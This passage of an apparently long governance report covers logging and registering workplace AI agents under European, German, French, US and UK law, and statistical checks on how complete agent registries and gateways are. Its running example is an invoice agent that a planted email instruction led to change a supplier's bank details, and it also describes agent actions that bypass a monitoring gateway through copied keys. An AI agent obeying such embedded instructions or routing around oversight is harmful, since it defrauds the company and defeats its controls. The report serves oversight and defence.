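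A company that may want to use gateway logs in disciplinary cases should tell staff before it starts collecting them. If it has told staff that the logs are only for security, it should not use them to measure how hard employees work.

### Works councils in France and Germany

French law adds duties towards the workforce as a whole. Under articles L1222-4 and L2312-38 of the Labour Code, an employer may monitor staff during working time, but only with tools it has disclosed to them and their works council beforehand, according to a court ruling quoted by LégiSocial. The employer must consult the council before deciding to introduce the tool, according to the text reproduced by French Business Law. Prévention BTP's *Article L2312-38 du Code du travail* (2022) lists this duty among those for companies with at least 50 employees. The council gives an opinion but has no veto.

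An employer can't avoid the consultation by calling a deployment a pilot. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre considered new tools that all the employees concerned were already using, at least in part, under real working conditions. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the court treated this "pilot phase" as the first stage of deployment, which required prior consultation. A silent trial of detection software on employees' laptops could well count as deployment too. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would start after the workforce has been informed and consulted.

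Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, quoted by the Bundestag's research service, requires employers to get the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The rule applies only where employees have elected a works council.

German courts read "intended" broadly, asking only whether a device is objectively capable of monitoring people, as Hornung and Lurtz (2018) explain. A gateway that records which employee each agent worked for would meet that test even if the security team never looked at anyone's performance. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023), from the German digital industry's association, asked lawmakers to restrict co-determination to data that employers actually use for monitoring. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt*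 (2025), from an employers' association, still describes the broader rule.

Südwesttextil also mentions a Hamburg labour court ruling that the works council had no such right where employees used ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they did there, so it could not monitor them. If the company moves those employees to a company account with central logs, the works council gains a say because the company can then see what they do. The company should therefore open negotiations with the works council before it buys the gateway.

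CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* recommends listing both the monitoring a system makes possible and the monitoring the employer wants to use. Its example is meeting minutes written by Copilot, which show who said what. For the invoice agent, an agreement could let the security team trace harmful changes but forbid reports that rank employees by their use of agents.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

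US law relies more on notice and consent. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but makes exceptions for consent and some business uses, so employers commonly ask staff to accept a monitoring policy. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. California gives employees of many larger businesses a right to see the data their employer holds about them. No federal law creates works councils like Germany's.

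The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so most of the duties on legal basis, data minimisation, notice and impact assessment apply there too. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK data protection regulator tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that meets their purpose. British employees have no general right to veto monitoring technology, although some have a right to be consulted. An international company could adopt the EU rules everywhere, but it would still need a separate agreement with each German works council whose consent is required.

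### Laws that require logs and asset lists

Other laws push companies to keep more records. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority) must monitor how a high-risk system works, report serious incidents and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that this duty to inform doesn't cover other AI systems.

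These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union published in July 2026, moved them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change often, so a company relying on this exemption would need a version history to show that the agent's design had not changed significantly.

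The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because recording invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is much more likely to qualify. A monitoring product could also qualify if it is meant to evaluate employees' performance and behaviour, so a security team should be wary of buying one that scores people.

These rules are hard to apply to shadow agents. A company can't keep logs it doesn't control, and Canale and Soulis leave open whether an employer counts as the deployer of a tool an employee uses without permission.

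Security and financial rules mainly require organisations to list their systems, not to record the content that passes through them. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity includes asset management among the measures it requires of organisations in important sectors. DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. Article 8 requires financial firms to identify their software and hardware assets, keep inventories of them and update these after major changes. An agent that changes payment records is hard to exclude from a list of software assets, even though neither law was written with agents in mind. Its entry needs to include its owner, purpose and connections, but not its users' prompts.

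The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Keeping an agent's logs for six months to a year would usually satisfy both the AI Act and CNIL's recommendation. Some of these rules may change, because the EU was still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity in July 2026. The law firm Freshfields reported that agreement was expected in the first half of 2027.

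### Full prompts or only tool names

The hardest choice is how much of an agent's text to keep. For the false invoice, three levels of detail would give these results:

| What the log keeps | What it shows about the false invoice | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and targets | agent-0147 changed a particular supplier's record at 9:10 | When the analyst's agent ran and which suppliers it handled |
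| The same, plus old and new values for risky changes | The account number ending in 4417 became one ending in 9032 | Slightly more, such as the bank details of a self-employed supplier |
| Full prompts and responses | The new number came from the email and not from the analyst's instruction | Everything she typed and every message the agent read |

CNIL's 2021 recommendation is closest to the first level. It calls for logging the person, the time, the type of operation and a reference to the data, and advises against copying the data itself into the log. Even a file name, such as "sick leave appeal", can reveal private matters about whoever opened the file, so the log should record the file's number instead of its name.

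If the log recorded only tool names and targets, an investigator could still find the false email if it remained in the mailbox. But the log wouldn't prove that the model had received it, and nobody could rerun the model with the same input. If the attacker's instruction was on a web page that later disappeared, the investigator might find nothing. The analyst would then have trouble showing that she hadn't asked for the change, so less logging doesn't always protect the employee.

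Logging full prompts would clear her quickly, but it would also create a second copy of the invoices, emails and personal remarks that pass through the agent. Anyone who broke into the log could read them all, and deleting an email from the mailbox would not delete the copy in the log.

The second level is a sensible default because it lets the company detect and reverse a harmful change without storing whole conversations. Storing full text is easier to justify for the invoice agent, which follows one fixed instruction and handles mostly business documents, than for a general assistant that 300 people use for tasks ranging from budgets to difficult emails. The company could keep the invoice agent's full text in a separate encrypted store for 90 days and require two people to approve each search. Thirty days would be cheaper and more private, but a supplier might not ask about a missing payment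 until after the text had been deleted.

For the general assistant, the gateway could delete text after a day unless a monitoring rule raises an alert. This protects most conversations, but it also deletes the text behind any attack that no rule detects. The registry should record which level applies to each agent, because an agent that moves from drafting emails to changing payment records needs a new decision about its logs.

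## Testing whether the registry and gateway are complete

A registry can show that one of its records lacks an owner, but it contains nothing about agents that nobody registered. If it lists 114 agents and every field is filled in, the company may have 114 agents or 400. The gateway's log is limited in the same way, because it has no entries for requests that went around the gateway. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that protecting a log against tampering doesn't help, because it can prove that nobody altered an entry but can't reveal one that the software never wrote.

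To check whether the registry and gateway are complete, the company needs evidence from outside them. It can compare two separate searches for agents, check the records of the systems that agents act on, or plant test agents and count how many the security team finds.

### Estimating the number of unseen agents

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Security teams can use the same method to estimate the number of agents from the overlap between two searches.

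Suppose the identity provider's logs reveal 120 agents and endpoint scans reveal 80, with 48 agents in both lists. The identity logs therefore include 48 of the 80 agents from the scans, or 60%. If they include the same share of all agents, the total is

*N* = 120 × 80 / 48 = 200.

The company knows of 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 agents, so about 48 of the estimated 200 are unseen. A registry that lists 114 agents covers 75% of the known agents but only 57% of the estimated total.

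Chance affects the size of the overlap. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of disease reporting, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and gives a 95% confidence interval. In this example, the corrected formula gives a total of about 199 agents, with an interval from 172 to 226, so between 20 and 74 are unseen. The interval allows only for chance, not for errors in the lists or in the method's assumptions.

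A common error is failing to match two entries for the same agent. The invoice agent might appear as "invoice helper" in one list and as a Python program in the other. If the team misses eight such matches, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 240.

False finds also inflate the estimate. If 16 of the 80 programs from the endpoint scans are ordinary scripts, the correct calculation is 120 × 64 / 48, or 160 agents instead of 200. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the code of a very large computer-checked proof, where a complete index gave the true count. A text search whose matches were 81.8% correct produced an estimate 1.22 times the true count, which is almost exactly 1/0.818.

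### When both searches find the same kinds of agent

The calculation assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to appear in the other. That is often untrue. A commercial coding agent has an installer and a company sign-in, so both searches find it easily, while a home-made script can escape both. Splitting the same 152 agents into two classes, with invented figures, shows how much this matters:

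| | Identity logs | Endpoint scans | Both | Estimated total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 60 | 56 | 42 | 80 | 6 |
| Home-made agents | 60 | 24 | 6 | 240 | 162 |
| Sum of the two classes | 120 | 80 | 48 | 320 | 168 |
| One calculation for all agents | 120 | 80 | 48 | 200 | 48 |

The single calculation misses 120 agents because the easily found products make both searches look more thorough than they are. The company should therefore estimate each class separately, although an estimate based on an overlap of only six agents is very uncertain.

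The error can also go the other way. Suppose 40 of the 120 agents in the identity logs run in a supplier's cloud, where endpoint scans can't find them. Without those 40, the estimate for agents on laptops is 80 × 80 / 48, or about 133, of which 21 are unseen. The company needs a different second source, such as the supplier's administration page, to estimate how many cloud agents are missing.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, describe a way to test how much the assumption matters. Take the odds that an agent missing from the endpoint scans appears in the identity logs, and divide them by the same odds for an agent that the scans found. If the result is ξ, then

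unseen agents = 48/ξ.

When the searches are independent, ξ is 1. If agents the scans missed have half the odds of appearing in the identity logs that agents the scans found have, ξ is 0.5 and 96 agents are unseen. Nobody can estimate ξ from the two lists alone, so someone has to justify a range from knowledge of how the searches work. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption. In their study of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, the same 4,400 recorded deaths gave an estimated total of 9,691 under one assumption and 16,941 under another.

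Security teams can make their lists dependent by sharing what they find. Suppose 18 of the 48 matches exist only because the endpoint team told the identity team where to look. Without those tips, the identity list would have 102 agents and the overlap would be 30, so the estimated total would be 272 instead of 200. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and advise recording who referred each case and when. The two teams should therefore keep their original lists and dates, even if they later merge the lists.

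Adding a third source doesn't always solve the problem. Jones and colleagues combined three official lists of people with drug problems in England, containing 192,551 people in all. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly but gave estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000. When two sources are closely related, it may be better to merge them, as *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did with two official death records before comparing them with church records. A company could similarly merge two lists from the same laptop sensor and compare the result with its identity logs.

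Some agents cannot appear in either source, such as one that runs on an employee's home computer and uses only a copied database key. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* lists a non-zero chance of being found in both rounds as one of the method's assumptions. If the company had 60 such agents, its two lists would still contain 120 and 80 agents, with 48 on both, and the estimate would still be 200 when the true number was 260.

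### Finding actions that missed the gateway

The systems that agents act on provide the best outside check on the gateway. If the finance database recorded 1,000 changes by agents last month and the gateway has matching entries for 930, then 70 changes either bypassed the gateway or disappeared from its log. The database's log may also be incomplete, and it attributes changes that an agent makes with a person's key to that person.

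Theodoro, who works on a commercial AI gateway, tested whether overlapping logs can be used to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The test replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the programs that deliver the logs. On average, 6.8% of a session's actions appeared in no log. The estimate combined two activity logs with the final state of the systems, such as the records the agents had changed.

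The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because each interruption affected both activity logs at once. A company should therefore compare its logs with what changed in its systems.

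In a separate simulation, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway. Intervals estimated from the gateway's own numbering almost never contained the true total, because the bypassing actions never received a number. Intervals estimated from three sources contained it in 92.6% of trials.

That estimate can also fail without warning. When the simulated logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, its success rate fell to 18.7%, but its intervals barely widened. It also became unreliable when agents ran many actions through a script that the logs recorded as a single call. A team should check how its logs can fail before using this method.

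### Planting test agents

In a seeded test, someone outside the discovery team places harmless agents around the company and counts how many the team finds. Takamatsu and colleagues describe software engineering experiments that used the same idea. Researchers put known defects back into documents to test methods for estimating how many defects inspectors had missed.

An internal auditor could keep a sealed list of the test agents with their locations, credentials and removal dates. The departments and employees whose computers will host the agents should agree to the test beforehand. The discovery team can know that a test will take place this quarter, but not where or on what date.

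The test agents need dummy data and accounts that can't affect real records. Invalid model keys, as in the test by Canale and Soulis, let them leave realistic traces without sending any data. To test the gateway, an agent could also make a fixed series of harmless tool calls, including one that the gateway should refuse and one that tries to reach a test database directly.

Test agents should start the way real ones do. In Canale and Soulis's first run, an AI coding agent operated the test, and their detector attributed a test MCP server to that coding agent. They fixed this by starting each test program through a separate launcher. A company could start its test agents with an ordinary scheduled task and leave them in place for several weeks, so that the security team has to find them through its normal searches.

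Here are invented results from a 30-day test with six agents of each class:

| Class | Found | Exact 95% interval | Median time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial coding agents | 6 of 6 | 54–100% | 1 day |
| Cloud agents connected to company mail | 5 of 6 | 36–99.6% | 4 days |
| Home-made scripts on laptops | 2 of 6 | 4–78% | Over 30 days |
| Server agents with copied keys | 1 of 6 | 0.4–64% | Over 30 days |

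The medians include agents that nobody found. If those were left out, a team that found one script on the first day and missed five others could look very fast.

The auditor should also measure the time from discovery to revocation, which ends when the agent's credentials no longer work. The auditor can check this by trying the credentials, since a closed support ticket doesn't prove that anyone disabled them.

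The team found 14 of the 24 planted agents overall, or 58%, but that figure depends on the mix of agents. With 20 commercial coding agents and four home-made scripts, the same team would probably find about 21 of 24, or 88%. A company can raise its score by planting agents that are easier to find, so it should publish the result for each class of agent.

### What a small test can prove

Finding 12 of 12 test agents sounds like proof that the team finds nearly everything. However, a team that finds only 73.5% of agents would still find all 12 about once in 40 tests, since 0.735¹² ≈ 0.025. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. When a team finds all *n* agents, the lower end is

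0.025^(1/*n*).

| Test agents, all found | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 74% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 72 | 95% |

A company therefore needs to plant 72 agents and find them all to claim a discovery rate of at least 95% on this basis. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give an absurd interval of 100% to 100% for 12 of 12. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, notes that the exact method often gives wider intervals than necessary.

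The calculation also assumes that each agent is a separate test. Twelve copies of one script on similar laptops are closer to a single test, because whatever reveals one copy will probably reveal the others.

### Four measures and how to game them

Four measures can track the registry and gateway between tests:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Living owners | Active agents whose owner still works for the company and confirmed the role this quarter / all known active agents |
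| Gateway share | Agent actions in sensitive systems with a matching gateway entry / all agent actions in those systems' own logs |
| Time to decision | Median number of days from discovering an agent to deciding whether to approve, change or remove it |
| Dead credentials | Retired agents with no working credentials / all retired agents |

A manager can raise the share of living owners to 100% by putting one person's name on 150 agents or by deleting records without owners. The company should also count agents per owner, include unregistered agents in the total, and ask a few owners each quarter what their agents do.

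A high **gateway share** can hide the most dangerous actions if they bypass the gateway. If 9,990 supplier lookups go through the gateway and ten changes to bank details go around it, the share is still 99.9%, so changes and lookups need separate figures. A department can also raise its share by removing a troublesome system from the list of sensitive systems, so someone outside the department should control that list. Actions that agents take with copied personal keys also need attention, because they may not be counted as agent actions.

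Teams can lower their reported **time to decision** by approving everything unread, recording discoveries late, or leaving out open cases. For example, if a team decides on four agents in two days each and six others have waited 60 days, the median is two days for the closed cases but at least 60 for all ten. Planted agents help check the reported time because the auditor knows when each one went in.

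Testing only the token in the registry can easily inflate the figure for **dead credentials**. The invoice agent also had a copied database key, which could keep working after the token expired. An auditor should try every credential the agent is known to have used. A department can also keep an agent out of the figure by never marking it as retired, so agents that have done nothing for 90 days should count as retired unless their owners explain why they are still needed.

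### Signs of a control that exists only on paper

Some warning signs require no statistics:

- The team has found no new agents for months, although employees can still create them. It may have stopped searching or may be checking only agents that are already in the registry.
- The gateway has never refused a request. It may still be in audit-only mode, or its rules may permit everything. A harmless request that breaks a rule will show whether blocking works.
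- Direct credentials are still in use. The finance database's log would show an agent's account signing in from somewhere other than the gateway.
- Some laptops have stopped reporting. Canale and Soulis treat a computer that sends no scan summary for more than a day as a warning sign, since someone may have disabled the scanner.
- One person approves every request within seconds, including requests that arrive together.
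- No agent has ever left the registry, and somebody moves all the review dates forward on the same day each year.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a small company may really have no new agents in a quiet month. But if the team also misses a test agent planted that month, the more likely explanation is that its search doesn't work.
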